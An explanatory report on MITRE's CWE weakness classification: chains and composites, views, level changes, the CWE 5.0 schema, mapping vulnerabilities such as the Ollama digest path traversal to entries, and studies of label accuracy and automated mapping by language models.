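ChildOf links record that one weakness is a more specific kind of another. Other types of link record similarity, cause and joint presence. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.10 and Version 4.11* gives the number of links of each type in version 4.11, released in April 2023:

| Relationship from X to Y | Meaning | Links |
|---|---|---|
| ChildOf | X is a more specific form of Y | 5,220 |
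| PeerOf | X and Y are similar, and neither is the parent | 172 |
| CanPrecede | X can create the conditions for Y | 136 |
| Requires | X exists only when Y and certain other weaknesses are present | 13 |

The ChildOf total covers all views and seems to include weaknesses' memberships in groupings, so it is higher than the number of true parent-child links. Even so, MITRE has recorded far more about what kind of mistake a weakness is than about what it causes.

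#### Chains

A *chain* is a sequence of weaknesses in which one leads to the next. MITRE calls the earlier weakness primary and the later one resultant. A chain that is common enough gets its own CWE number. CWE-680, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow", is one of these named chains.

Suppose a program stores a list of 16-byte items. It multiplies the number of items by 16 and reserves that many bytes of memory. If it keeps the result as a 32-bit number that cannot be negative, the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, after which it starts again from zero. If an attacker claims to be sending 268,435,457 items, the result should be 4,294,967,312, but the program gets 16. It reserves space for one item and then starts copying in the rest, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

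The faulty multiplication is an integer overflow (CWE-190), and writing past the end of the reserved space is a buffer overflow. An analyst who looked only at the corrupted memory would record the buffer overflow and miss the calculation that caused it. A programmer who knew about the chain would check the number of items before multiplying.

Version 4.11 has only three StartsWith links, which identify the first weakness in a named chain. Most chains have no CWE number of their own. MITRE describes one such chain in a note on a real example in the CWE-95 entry. In a program that processes the information stored in image files, a faulty search pattern (CWE-625) matches the wrong end of a piece of text, which allows eval injection. The flaw is in the KEV catalog, so attackers have used this chain.

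#### Composites

A *composite* needs several weaknesses at the same time, much like Christey's multi-factor vulnerability. MITRE also uses Christey's example of following a symbolic link, which is now CWE-61. Its component weaknesses have their own entries: predictable names (CWE-340), overly loose permissions (CWE-732) and race conditions (CWE-362).

Cross-site request forgery, CWE-352, is also a composite. A malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, where the visitor is logged in. Because the request includes valid login details, the bank carries it out. The attack depends on several conditions, including the bank's site failing to check where the request came from and the visitor's login still being valid. CWE users often talk about it as one weakness because they encounter it as a single problem.

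MITRE informally uses "loose composite" for a name that the public treats as one weakness but that covers several unrelated ones. An "insecure temporary file" may have the wrong permissions or be part of a race condition, and either problem can occur without the other. A loose composite is closer to a narrow grouping than to a true composite.

According to MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, chains and composites, which had no formal place in earlier classification schemes, might help explain why it is so difficult to make security classes mutually exclusive. This explanation fits the integer overflow example, which contains two mistakes that each deserve an entry. It explains only part of Bishop and Bailey's problem. Their four descriptions of the xterm flaw mostly covered the same gap between checking and opening a file from different viewpoints, and an analyst who breaks a flaw into its component weaknesses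 still has to choose a viewpoint.

### Views for different readers

CWE 5.0 has 58 views. Some are *slices*, which are flat lists with no relationships between their entries. MITRE fills some slices with a filter, as in CWE-658, which selects weaknesses that can occur in C programs. It fills others by naming the members directly, as in CWE-635, which lists the entries that the NVD used from 2008 to 2016. MITRE also has a slice for quality problems that only indirectly lead to vulnerabilities, such as code that is hard to maintain. That list is probably more useful to a developer than to an analyst looking for the cause of a break-in.

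Other views are *graphs*, which give relationships as well as members. Four of them serve quite different readers:

- CWE-1000 is for people who study weaknesses or look for related ones. It has 954 of the 956 weaknesses and no groupings.
- CWE-699, "Software Development", arranges weaknesses under topics that programmers recognise.
- CWE-1194, "Hardware Design", does the same for chip designers. Its groupings include "Debug and Test Problems" and "Power, Clock, and Reset Concerns".
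- CWE-1003, "Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities", has 130 weaknesses and is for databases such as the NVD, whose analysts often have only a short public description to work from.

CWE-1000 is supposed to include every weakness, so the two missing ones are presumably an oversight or unfinished work. MITRE called this view "Natural Hierarchy" in an April 2008 draft and "Research Concepts" from that September. In October 2026, it became "Complete Weakness Hierarchy". The latest name is the most useful because it describes the view's contents without implying that the arrangement is natural or that only researchers need it.

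Each parent link in the CWE data carries the number of the view in which it applies. In version 4.20, code injection and eval injection appeared in these places:

| View | CWE-94, code injection | CWE-95, eval injection |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1000 | Child of CWE-74 and CWE-913 | Child of CWE-94 |
| CWE-699 | In the grouping CWE-137, Data Neutralization Issues | Absent |
| CWE-1003 | Child of CWE-74 | Absent |
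| CWE-1008, Architectural Concepts | In the grouping CWE-1019, Validate Inputs | In the grouping CWE-1019, Validate Inputs |

CWE-699, a view for programmers, lists code injection under data neutralization, with other mistakes in handling outside text. CWE-1008, a view for system designers, lists it under the defence that should have been in place. Only CWE-1000 shows that code injection is also a failure to control the program's own code.

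The simplified view also doesn't distinguish code injection from eval injection, so an analyst who uses only CWE-1003 has to record the Python program's flaw as CWE-94. This makes the choice easier and probably more consistent, because a public description may not mention `eval`. But nobody can tell from those records how often `eval` was responsible. The choice of view can also affect which weaknesses appear in a ranking such as the CWE Top 25.

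MITRE has reintroduced something close to exclusive classes in one of its views. Version 4.11 added CWE-1400, "Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends", with 22 groupings such as "Memory Safety", "Injection" and "File Handling". It also added 933 ChildOf links for these entries, the same as the number of weaknesses in that version, which suggests that each weakness has exactly one place. An analyst can then add up the counts for the groupings without counting any flaw twice, as long as each flaw has only one CWE entry. The full hierarchy keeps the second parents for people who need them.

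### Entries that change level

An abstraction level is an editor's judgement, and MITRE has often revised it. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, apart from promoting ten Classes to Pillars, it moved 89 entries between Class, Base and Variant. That was about one in eight of the 714 weaknesses in version 3.0. The moves went in both directions:

| Change of level | Version 3.0 to 4.0 | Version 4.10 to 4.11 |
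|---|---|---|
| Class to Base | 12 | 0 |
| Base to Class | 18 | 2 |
| Base to Variant | 24 | 11 |
| Variant to Base | 34 | 9 |
| Class to Variant | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 22 |

Code injection moved from Class to Base and eval injection from Base to Variant, so the path described above had different levels in 2017. "Integer Coercion Error", CWE-192, moved straight from Class to Variant, at least when the two versions are compared directly. "Untrusted Search Path", CWE-426, changed from a composite to an ordinary Base.

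Some of these changes were to be expected, because MITRE was creating a new top level and reorganising much of the list. It removed 912 of the 3,490 ChildOf links in version 3.0. The changes in version 4.11 are harder to explain this way. MITRE added no Pillars, renamed no entries and changed only seven descriptions, so at least 15 of the 22 entries moved to a new level with their descriptions unchanged.

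Several of the moves look like corrections. "Insufficient Psychological Acceptability" (security measures so inconvenient that people avoid them) and "Reliance on Security Through Obscurity" went from Base to Class. Both describe broad design failures that could occur in almost any product. CWE-587 went from Base to Variant, which also fits the rule, because setting a pointer to a fixed address involves a behaviour, a resource and a property, and happens only in languages that have pointers.

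Two entries returned to levels that they had left by version 4.0. CWE-323, which covers reusing a nonce (a number that an encryption scheme should use only once with a given key), went from Base to Variant and back to Base. CWE-585, which covers an empty synchronized block in a Java program, went from Variant to Base and back to Variant. Either at least one decision about each entry was wrong, or the rule allowed both levels.

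The rule probably did allow CWE-323 to be either a Base or a Variant. Its entry describes a behaviour (reuse), a resource (the nonce and key) and arguably a technology (encryption), and a weakness with three dimensions can sit at either level. Twenty of the 22 changes in version 4.11 were between these two levels, as were 58 of the 89 earlier ones. One would expect this pattern if the overlapping ranges caused disagreement, but the counts do not prove that they did, because Base and Variant may simply contain more entries than the other levels and so have more candidates for a move. MITRE could test the rule by giving several editors the same descriptions and comparing the levels they choose.

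Few of MITRE's edits change an entry's level. In version 4.11, MITRE made major changes to 1,284 entries, but only 22 entries changed level. Major changes include most edits beyond capitalization and punctuation. The amount of editing varies widely between releases. *Differences between Version 4.0 and Version 4.1* lists 211 entries with major changes, *Differences between Version 4.9 and Version 4.10* lists 642, and *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* lists 66.

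Changes of level can affect analyses that use levels to judge old data. Suppose a company required its analysts to choose a Base or Variant for every vulnerability. It would have rejected CWE-94 as too general under version 3.0 but accepted it under version 4.0, so its share of "specific" assignments would have gone up even if its analysts were no more careful. A study that compares several years should therefore state which CWE version it used for the levels, and preferably apply one version to all the years.

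### The data model of CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0 came with Schema 8.0, a new set of rules for the files in which MITRE publishes the list. The most visible change is that "Grouping" replaces "Category". MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) attributes the change to longstanding confusion between categories and Classes. The two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, and the entries could look alike. CWE-137, "Data Neutralization Issues", was a category, while CWE-138, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements", is a Class. Only CWE-138 describes a mistake, so only it can be a parent whose children are more specific forms of it.

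"Grouping" should make this easier to understand, but MITRE has not replaced the old word everywhere. Its page for CWE-1000, updated on the day of the release, still uses "categories" in its text and counts. Software also needs changes, because a program that searches the new files for an element called `Category` will find none. This is one reason MITRE published version 4.21 in the old format.

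Schema 8.0 also lets MITRE record an entry's dimensions directly. Previously, readers had to work them out from the name and description, as with CWE-323. The new field should show whether an entry is about a behaviour, a resource, a property or a type of technology, so readers can see what its editor thought was important. A separate field, `Technical_Nuance`, holds short explanations of fine distinctions that would make the main description too long.

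Dimensions can now appear on relationships as well. The old ChildOf link recorded that one weakness was more specific than another, but not how. In MITRE's example, a link records that the child concerns a more specific kind of resource. On the path to eval injection, the link from CWE-74 to CWE-94 could specify the resource, because the injected output is now code. The link from CWE-94 to CWE-95 could specify the behaviour, because the product evaluates the code immediately. For CWE-1336, the relevant dimension might be the technology, since the entry is about template engines.

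This information would also explain why sibling entries can overlap. CWE-95 narrows code injection by how the code runs, while CWE-1336 narrows it by where the mistake occurs, so a template engine that passes a visitor's text to `eval` could fit both. Links can now include notes for cases like this, and MITRE has added an Overlaps relationship for entries that partly cover the same weaknesses.

MITRE made a related correction to its description of CWE-1000. In version 4.18, it described the view as organised mainly by "abstractions of behaviors". In version 5.0, it added "and other dimensions". This is more accurate because many children share their parent's behaviour and differ only in the resource or technology. For example, "On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control" is improper access control in a particular part of a chip.

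In version 4.21, which uses the old format, MITRE puts some of the new information into notes and reduces or omits the rest. A program that reads only the 4.x files may therefore not have enough information to identify which dimension separates a child from its parent.

The new fields could make level assignments easier to check. If an editor records one dimension for an entry and labels it a Variant, a program can flag the mismatch. But version 5.0 keeps the overlapping ranges, so an entry with three recorded dimensions can still be either a Base or a Variant.

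## Assigning a real vulnerability to a weakness

Root cause mapping means finding the CWE entry that describes the mistake behind a particular vulnerability. The analyst usually starts from a CVE Record, which may describe the vulnerability in only a sentence or two, and must choose from more than 900 weaknesses. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* acknowledges that the people who handle vulnerabilities do not yet do this accurately at scale.

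### MITRE's procedure

CVE descriptions mix three kinds of information, which MITRE asks analysts to separate first. Some words describe the weakness, such as "missing authentication" or "improper bounds check". Others describe what an attacker needs beforehand, such as "admin user", or what the attacker gains, such as "execute malicious code". Only the words that describe the weakness help identify the CWE entry. "Unauthenticated attacker", for example, means only that the attacker does not have to log in. That is also true of someone who exploits SQL injection in a public search page, so the phrase does not by itself indicate an access control weakness.

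The rest of the procedure, which MITRE also gives in shorter form in MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips*, runs roughly like this:

1. Find the words that describe the mistake. If the description has none, look in the advisory and other references.
2. Search the CWE website for those words, whatever the level of the entries that come up.
3. Read the name and description of each candidate, and check its level and mapping notes.
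4. Look at its parents, children and peers for a better fit. Choose a Base or Variant where possible, and a Class only if no accurate Base or Variant exists.
5. Ask a colleague with different skills to check the choice.
6. If nothing fits, tell MITRE, because the list may have a gap.

In one worked example from MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance*, the mapping depends heavily on the references. The vulnerability's description mentions only "improper access control", which is enough to assign the Pillar CWE-284 but nothing more specific. A linked advisory adds that the product doesn't check what a user is authorized to do, which leads to CWE-285, "Improper Authorization", and then to its child CWE-862, "Missing Authorization". The advisory also says that the product numbers its files in sequence, so an attacker can guess the identifiers, and MITRE adds CWE-340 for the predictable numbers.

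### The flaw in Ollama

Ollama is a program for downloading and running language models on one's own computer. It locates a model's files by their digests, which are strings computed from the files' contents. The kind of digest Ollama uses has exactly 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). According to MITRE's CVE record, *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), Ollama versions earlier than 0.1.34 did not check that a digest had this form before using it to build a file path.

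Suppose that the files are in a directory called `/models/blobs/`, and that a malicious server supplies `../../etc/passwd` as a digest. Ollama joins the two:

```
/models/blobs/../../etc/passwd
```

Each `..` moves up one directory, so the path leads to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that has nothing to do with models.

The useful phrase in the description is "does not validate the format of the digest". A search for input validation leads to CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", which is a Class. Its child CWE-1287, a Base entry that analysts may use, covers products that do not properly check that input is of the expected type. The `../` points to a second weakness, path traversal. The general entry for path traversal is CWE-22, and its child CWE-23 covers relative path traversal.

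The Ollama flaw should be assigned to both weaknesses, the unchecked digest and the relative path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-1287* lists the flaw as an example in which the first enables the second, so the two form a chain. The description of the flaw also suggests that the missing check comes first. It gives three kinds of bad digest that Ollama mishandled: too short, too long, and beginning with `../`. The missing check explains all three, but only the last involves path traversal. A check for 64 hexadecimal digits would also stop the traversal, because such a digest cannot contain a dot or a slash.

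An analyst could go wrong in several ways:

| Answer | Why someone might choose it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94, Code Injection | A write-up linked from the record calls the flaw an RCE (remote code execution) vulnerability | It names the impact. The digest is part of a path, and Ollama does not run it as code |
| CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information | The attacker may be able to read private files | This is also an impact, and many other mistakes can cause it |
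| CWE-20, Improper Input Validation | Ollama failed to validate input | It is true but too general, since it does not describe what Ollama should have checked |
| CWE-22, Path Traversal | The digest can begin with `../` | It leaves out the missing check, and CWE-23 is more specific |

The last answer is the official one. MITRE, acting as the CNA, published the record with "n/a" for the weakness. CISA later added CWE-22 through Vulnrichment, its programme for adding data to published records. CWE-22 is a reasonable choice, but a developer who saw only that label might concentrate on blocking `../` and leave the format unchecked. CWE-1287 is also debatable, because a digest of the wrong length arguably fits the neighbouring CWE-1286 too, which covers input with the wrong syntax.

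### Usage labels in the Top 25 data

MITRE puts a usage label on every entry to help analysts avoid poor choices. An analyst may assign vulnerabilities to an *Allowed* entry, and to an *Allowed-with-Review* entry after reading its mapping notes carefully. An analyst should not use a *Discouraged* entry and must not use a *Prohibited* one. Groupings are Prohibited because they are not weaknesses.

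The Top 25 data give some idea of how well people follow this advice. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) breaks down the mappings to the 25 ranked entries in each of two years:

| Usage label | 2024: entries | 2024: mappings | 2025: entries | 2025: mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 15 | 16,298 (82.33%) | 17 | 22,438 (79.19%) |
| Allowed-with-Review | 4 | 1,481 (7.48%) | 5 | 4,363 (15.40%) |
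| Discouraged | 6 | 2,017 (10.19%) | 3 | 1,535 (5.42%) |

No Prohibited entry reached the Top 25 in either year. By level, the same mappings divide as follows:

| Level | 2024: entries | 2024: mappings | 2025: entries | 2025: mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 508 (1.79%) |
| Class | 9 | 3,498 (17.67%) | 5 | 3,705 (13.08%) |
| Base | 14 | 14,342 (72.45%) | 15 | 20,351 (71.82%) |
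| Variant | 1 | 655 (3.31%) | 3 | 2,022 (7.14%) |
| Compound | 1 | 1,301 (6.57%) | 1 | 1,750 (6.18%) |

The compound entry is cross-site request forgery, which MITRE treats as equivalent to a Base for this purpose. An entry's level does not fully determine its label. The 2025 list has six entries at Class or Pillar level but only three entries labeled Discouraged, so an analyst may still use at least three of the six.

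MITRE regards the fall in Discouraged mappings as a marked improvement, because the share had been 10% or 11% in other years. Part of the fall comes from a change of method. In earlier years MITRE converted every mapping to the simplified view, CWE-1003, before counting, so a CNA's precise choice could be counted as a general one. For example, CWE-1287 is not in that view, so a correct mapping of the Ollama flaw would have become CWE-20, which is Discouraged. In 2025 MITRE counted the mappings as it received them, so the two columns do not measure exactly the same thing. However, MITRE reports that Discouraged mappings fell even under the old method, so some of the improvement is probably real.

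The tables also leave out every mapping to an entry below 25th place. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that over 16% of assignments in a large sample of open-source vulnerabilities used entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that 5.42% is too low an estimate for CVE Records generally.

### The 2025 review

Before ranking the weaknesses for 2025, MITRE asked CNAs to reconsider some of their own mappings, as its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes. The dataset held 39,080 records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. An automated scan flagged a record if its CWE entry was too abstract or commonly misused, or if a keyword matcher suggested a different entry. The matcher relies on phrases that MITRE staff have found to indicate particular weaknesses, though MITRE calls its keyword list imperfect.

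The scan flagged 9,468 records, or 24% of the total, from 281 CNAs. On 19 August 2025 MITRE emailed each CNA its batch for review. For the first time, the batches included suggestions from a language model. Chris Madden of Yahoo built the suggestion tool with the Root Cause Mapping Working Group, which MITRE and several other organisations, including Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, had set up in 2024. The tool had access to the whole CWE list and to examples of accurate mappings. In some cases it seemed to find technical details in a record's references that a human analyst would probably have missed for lack of time or expertise.

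By 17 November, 170 CNAs (60% of those contacted) had responded, but they covered only 2,459 records (26% of those flagged). MITRE combines corrections and confirmations in that total, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The rate for flagged records would be higher than the rate for all records, because MITRE had picked them out as suspicious. MITRE reports that reviewers did not always choose the language model's suggestions, but not how often CNAs accepted them.

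That left 7,009 flagged records without an answer, and MITRE's team reviewed some of them itself. One CNA accounted for 1,884. It had often chosen a correct specific entry and then added that entry's parent, which counts one mistake twice, so the team removed the parents. The team also reviewed 738 of 1,266 records that MITRE had published as CNA of last resort, often from limited information. It started with those where the researcher reporting the flaw had supplied enough detail.

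CNAs are taking on more of this work. According to MITRE, they supplied a CWE mapping for 53% of the records in the 2024 dataset and 67% in the 2025 dataset. MITRE cautions that a CNA with many records may have its own way of mapping them, as the one with the extra parents did. MITRE has not yet compared mapping practices across CNAs.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency between two analysts who map the same records independently is *raw agreement*, the share of records for which they choose the same entry. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a few entries are very common. For example, two analysts who assigned almost every record to cross-site scripting would agree on most records even if they had not read them.

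*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

```
kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)
```

Suppose two analysts sort the same 100 records into four entries, and each assigns 40 records to the first entry, 30 to the second, 20 to the third and 10 to the fourth. If they chose at random in those proportions, the probability that both would choose the first entry for a given record would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The other three entries add 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.30. If the analysts actually agree on 80 records, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71, which means they achieved about 71% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

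For CWE the correction is usually small, because analysts spread their choices over many entries. With chance agreement of 0.05, the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.79. A bigger problem is that ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. It counts a disagreement between CWE-22 and CWE-23 as heavily as one between CWE-22 and SQL injection, although CWE-23 is only a more specific form of CWE-22. A study of CWE mappings should therefore also report how many disagreements are between a parent entry and its child.

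Nong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84, but for an easier task. Two of them independently judged 100 test cases, choosing one of three answers for each: the existing label was acceptable, the label was wrong, or the software that disputed the label was wrong. Their kappa therefore does not measure whether two people would choose the same weakness from the whole list.

There is better evidence on how CNAs and the NVD differ over severity. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared 44,180 vulnerabilities that both had scored. For 194 of 266 CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight judgements that make up a CVSS score. Choosing a CWE entry is a different task, but these results make it hard to assume that two organisations describing the same flaw will agree.

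### Checking NVD labels against the code

Nong and colleagues took another approach and compared the labels in the NVD with the evidence in the code. They built a program, CWEAgent, that does not learn from NVD labels, because a program trained on them might repeat the errors it was supposed to find. It works in three stages:

- A language model writes a structured summary of each of the 842 CWE entries that analysts may use. The summary includes the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the impact, and how the entry differs from its neighbours.
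- A second model reads a vulnerability's description, advisory, patch and source code, and writes a summary in the same form. The program then compares the summaries and picks the closest entry. If it is unsure, it looks for more evidence, up to three times in all.
- When the program's choice differs from the NVD's, a third model decides whether the NVD label is still defensible.

The researchers ran CWEAgent on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026, all with a public fix:

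| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The NVD and CWEAgent chose the same entry | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two entries overlap and both are acceptable | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The NVD entry is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD entry | 564 | 3.63% |
| CWEAgent was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The first three rows add up to 81.07%, which Nong and colleagues call the "ambiguity-aware" rate. Most of the other 19% reflects CWEAgent's own errors rather than bad NVD labels. In those cases, the program disputed the NVD's label and the third model agreed with the NVD. On these figures, only 3.63% of the labels, or 564 cases, contradict the evidence. The researchers checked these cases by hand and confirmed 434 of them, or 2.8% of the sample. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the third model missed 16% of known errors in tests.

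Vulnerability labels sometimes confuse cause with impact, an error MITRE warns about. CVE-2026-26014 concerns a product that encrypts messages using random nonces, which can repeat under the same key. If they do, an attacker may recover the authentication key and forge messages. The NVD labels the vulnerability by its impact, as CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), although the underlying mistake is nonce reuse, CWE-323. A researcher searching for CWE-323 would therefore miss this case.

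Other patterns of error include confusing similar entries, such as two kinds of injection, and adding too many entries to one record. A table of simple corrections would not help much, because the 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right entries, and nearly 95% of those pairs occur only once.

The results also vary with the level of the NVD label. Sorting the twenty most common labels in the sample by level, and weighting them by number of records, gives these rates:

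| Level of NVD label | Records | Same entry as CWEAgent | Same or defensible | Contradicted by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar (1 entry) | 200 | 0% | 55.5% | 4.5% |
| Class (5 entries) | 1,705 | 10.3% | 67.6% | 3.3% |
| Base (11 entries) | 6,509 | 77.7% | 90.8% | 2.5% |
| Variant (2 entries) | 499 | 30.9% | 87.8% | 6.8% |
| Compound (1 entry) | 277 | 85.2% | 88.4% | 3.6% |

The figures for exact matches in the top two rows are low partly because CWEAgent cannot choose a Discouraged entry, so it can never match an NVD label of CWE-20, CWE-200, CWE-284 or CWE-400. The Variant row rests on only two entries. Most of its contradicted labels are for CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow, where the evidence contradicts almost 12% of the labels. A specific label is more useful than a general one when it is right, but it can be wrong in more ways. To use CWE-122 correctly, an analyst has to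 know that the program wrote past the end of a block, and that the block was in the heap, the part of memory that a program reserves as it runs. Some descriptions call a flaw a heap buffer overflow when the patch shows that the program only read past the end.

Nong and colleagues also argue that labels have got worse over time, but their evidence is weak. The share of contradicted labels rose from 0.99% in 2017 to 3.09% in 2026, but it peaked at 6.06% in 2019 and has gone up and down since. They also cite a fall in the ambiguity-aware rate from 86% in 2017 to 78% in 2026, but CWEAgent's own error rate rose from 13% to 19% over the same period, which accounts for most of the fall.

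Nong and colleagues found that the precision of labels varied more between the organisations that assigned the CVE numbers (CNAs) than between years, programming languages or severity levels. A user deciding whether to trust a label could therefore start by checking which CNA published the record. The NVD is not always a reliable check on a CNA, because the study also found cases in which a later NVD update added a wrong entry to a record that already had a correct one.

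### Automated mapping

CWEAgent can also serve as a mapping tool in its own right. Nong and colleagues tested it on 100 vulnerabilities covering 38 CWE entries, alongside two general language models that had to answer in a single step and TreeVul, an earlier program that classifies flaws from the code changes that fix them:

| System | Exact entry | Exact or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent | 85% | 92% |
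| Claude 4.6 Opus, single prompt | 74% | 83% |
| TreeVul | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, single prompt | 46% | 59% |

CWEAgent uses GPT-5.4-mini to study each vulnerability, so most of the rise from 46% to 85% must come from the extra evidence and the structured comparison. However, the test was easier than everyday work. The researchers kept a vulnerability only if two of them agreed that its NVD label was clearly right, which excluded hard and disputed cases.

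Most other tools work from the description alone, which takes much less work. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, trained a small language model on 234,770 descriptions and tested it on another 27,780, covering 205 CWE entries. The model's classification was correct 87.4% of the time. A much simpler program that weighs the words in a description reached 84.9%, which suggests that a few distinctive words are enough to classify most records.

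Those words help less with rare weaknesses. Mosievskiy also reports a *macro F1* score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each entry and averages the entries equally, so that a rare weakness counts as much as SQL injection. The model scored 60.7%, about 15 points better than the simpler program but far below the model's overall accuracy. A company could use such a model to sort ordinary web flaws, but relying on it to find unusual ones would be riskier. This test, too, left out disputed cases, because Mosievskiy kept only records on which the NVD and another language model agreed.

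On CTI-Bench, an outside test, the same model scored 75.6%, and a Cisco model 64 times its size scored 75.3%. The test's mapping task gives a model only the CVE description and asks for one CWE number, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). The Ollama flaw is a chain of two weaknesses, so one number would have to stand for both.

Language models also make some of the same mistakes as people. Summers told Help Net Security that a model trained on abstract or incorrect mappings tends to reproduce them, faster and at a larger scale. He added that models may treat words as equivalent when CWE gives them distinct meanings, and may guess a weakness from its impact. *CTIFoundry* (2026), a collection of security data for AI agents, includes instructions to read ten search results instead of stopping at three, because the right CWE entry often ranks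 between fifth and tenth, below better-known siblings.

The same instructions require the agent to always give an answer, because the test penalises a wrong answer and no answer equally. This makes sense in a test but is bad practice in a real database, where a forced mapping hides missing information and gaps in the list. A fairer test would include records that have no suitable entry and give credit for recognising them. CWE-CVE-Benchmark, a project to build a public test from expert mappings in MITRE's Top 25 data, planned to record other applicable entries as well as the root cause, which would at least allow for chains.

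### When the NVD has no answer

When the NVD cannot assign a CWE entry, it uses one of two placeholders instead. *NVD-CWE-noinfo* means the available information is not enough to identify the weakness. *NVD-CWE-Other* means the weakness does not match any entry in CWE-1003, the simplified view that NVD analysts normally use, according to MITRE.

A record with the placeholder NVD-CWE-Other may well have a suitable CWE entry outside the simplified view, which has only 130 weaknesses. CWE-CVE-Benchmark's *CVE-CWE Root Cause Mapping Dataset Requirements* estimates that published records use 400 to 500. In other cases, as with eval injection, the limited view leads to a broader label instead of a placeholder. For example, one flaw described in MITRE's guidance is recorded as CWE-125 because the exact entry, CWE-126, "Buffer Over-read", is not in the view.

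Since NIST narrowed its analysis on 15 April 2026, many records have not received even a placeholder. The Hacker News reported that NIST still gives priority to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, in software used by the federal government, and in critical software as defined by Executive Order 14028. CWE mapping is part of the analysis, so a record that NIST does not analyse will normally get no CWE entry from the NVD. Users can request an analysis by email, and NIST (2026) promises to schedule requests as resources allow.

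For the rest, the mapping has to come from the CNA or from CISA, as it did for Ollama. In the 2025 dataset, a third of the records had no mapping from their CNA, and unless CNAs supply the missing mappings, more records may end up with no CWE entry. Corrections may also take longer to reach the NVD. NIST used to reanalyse every record that changed after its analysis, but now does so only when it knows the change materially affects the data NIST added.

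The change may improve precision in some cases, because CNAs can choose from the whole list instead of 130 entries. It also makes missing data harder to interpret. NVD-CWE-noinfo means that an analyst reviewed the record but could not identify the weakness, whereas an empty field may mean only that nobody has looked. Unless counts that include records from before and after April 2026 keep the two separate, a fall in NIST's workload could look like a fall in the number of unclear reports.

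## Recognising and handling overlapping entries

An analyst can follow MITRE's mapping procedure correctly and still find several entries that fit. These two lines of C, adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, store a user's surname:

```
char *last_name = malloc(20);
strcpy(last_name, input);
```

The first line reserves 20 bytes on the heap. The second copies the user's text there without checking its length. If the user types the 24-character name "Very_very_long_last_name", the program copies 25 bytes, including the zero byte that marks the end of the text, and writes the last five beyond the buffer.

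Three entries describe this flaw correctly. CWE-120, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", describes how it happens. CWE-122, "Heap-based Buffer Overflow", describes where it happens, and CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write", describes the operation that goes wrong. Small changes to the program show that the entries depend on different things:

| Program | CWE-120 | CWE-122 | CWE-787 |
|---|---|---|---|
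| As above | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The buffer is on the stack, where functions keep their local variables | Fits | Does not fit (use CWE-121) | Fits |
| The programmer checks the length, but against a wrongly calculated buffer size | Does not fit (use CWE-131) | Fits | Fits |
| The program reads past the end instead of writing | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit (use CWE-125) |

CWE-120 fits MITRE's advice to name the root cause. CWE-122 seems to fit its preference for specific entries better, because CWE-122 is a Variant and CWE-120 is a Base. But MITRE notes that stack and heap overflows barely differ in the code, so there is usually no need to distinguish them. The difference matters mainly to attackers, who need different techniques to exploit them. CWE-120 is therefore probably the best choice for anyone who has seen the code.

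Many analysts have not seen the programming mistake behind a vulnerability. CVELogic's *CWE-122* lists 2,511 CVE Records under that entry. One of them, from July 2026, describes only a heap-based buffer overflow in Windows Media that lets an attacker execute code locally. This gives the location and the impact, but not whether the programmer forgot a check or miscalculated a size. GCVE's *CWE 120* notes that testing tools such as AddressSanitizer, which adds memory checks to a program during compilation, also report the error condition but not the mistake that led to it.

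### Why entries overlap

Some overlap is deliberate. Every unchecked copy that overruns a buffer is also an out-of-bounds write, so CWE-120 is a child of CWE-787. When a parent and child both fit, the analyst should choose the child if the evidence supports the extra detail.

CWE-120 and CWE-122 are harder to separate because neither contains the other. Both are children of CWE-787, but CWE-120 narrows it by the missing check and CWE-122 by the kind of memory. GCVE's *CWE 122* shows a further parent, CWE-788, which covers access after the end of a buffer, so the same flaws can also be divided by direction. All these links belong to CWE-1000, whose buffer overflow entries overlap even though Risk Based Prioritization describes it as built to maximise mutual exclusivity.

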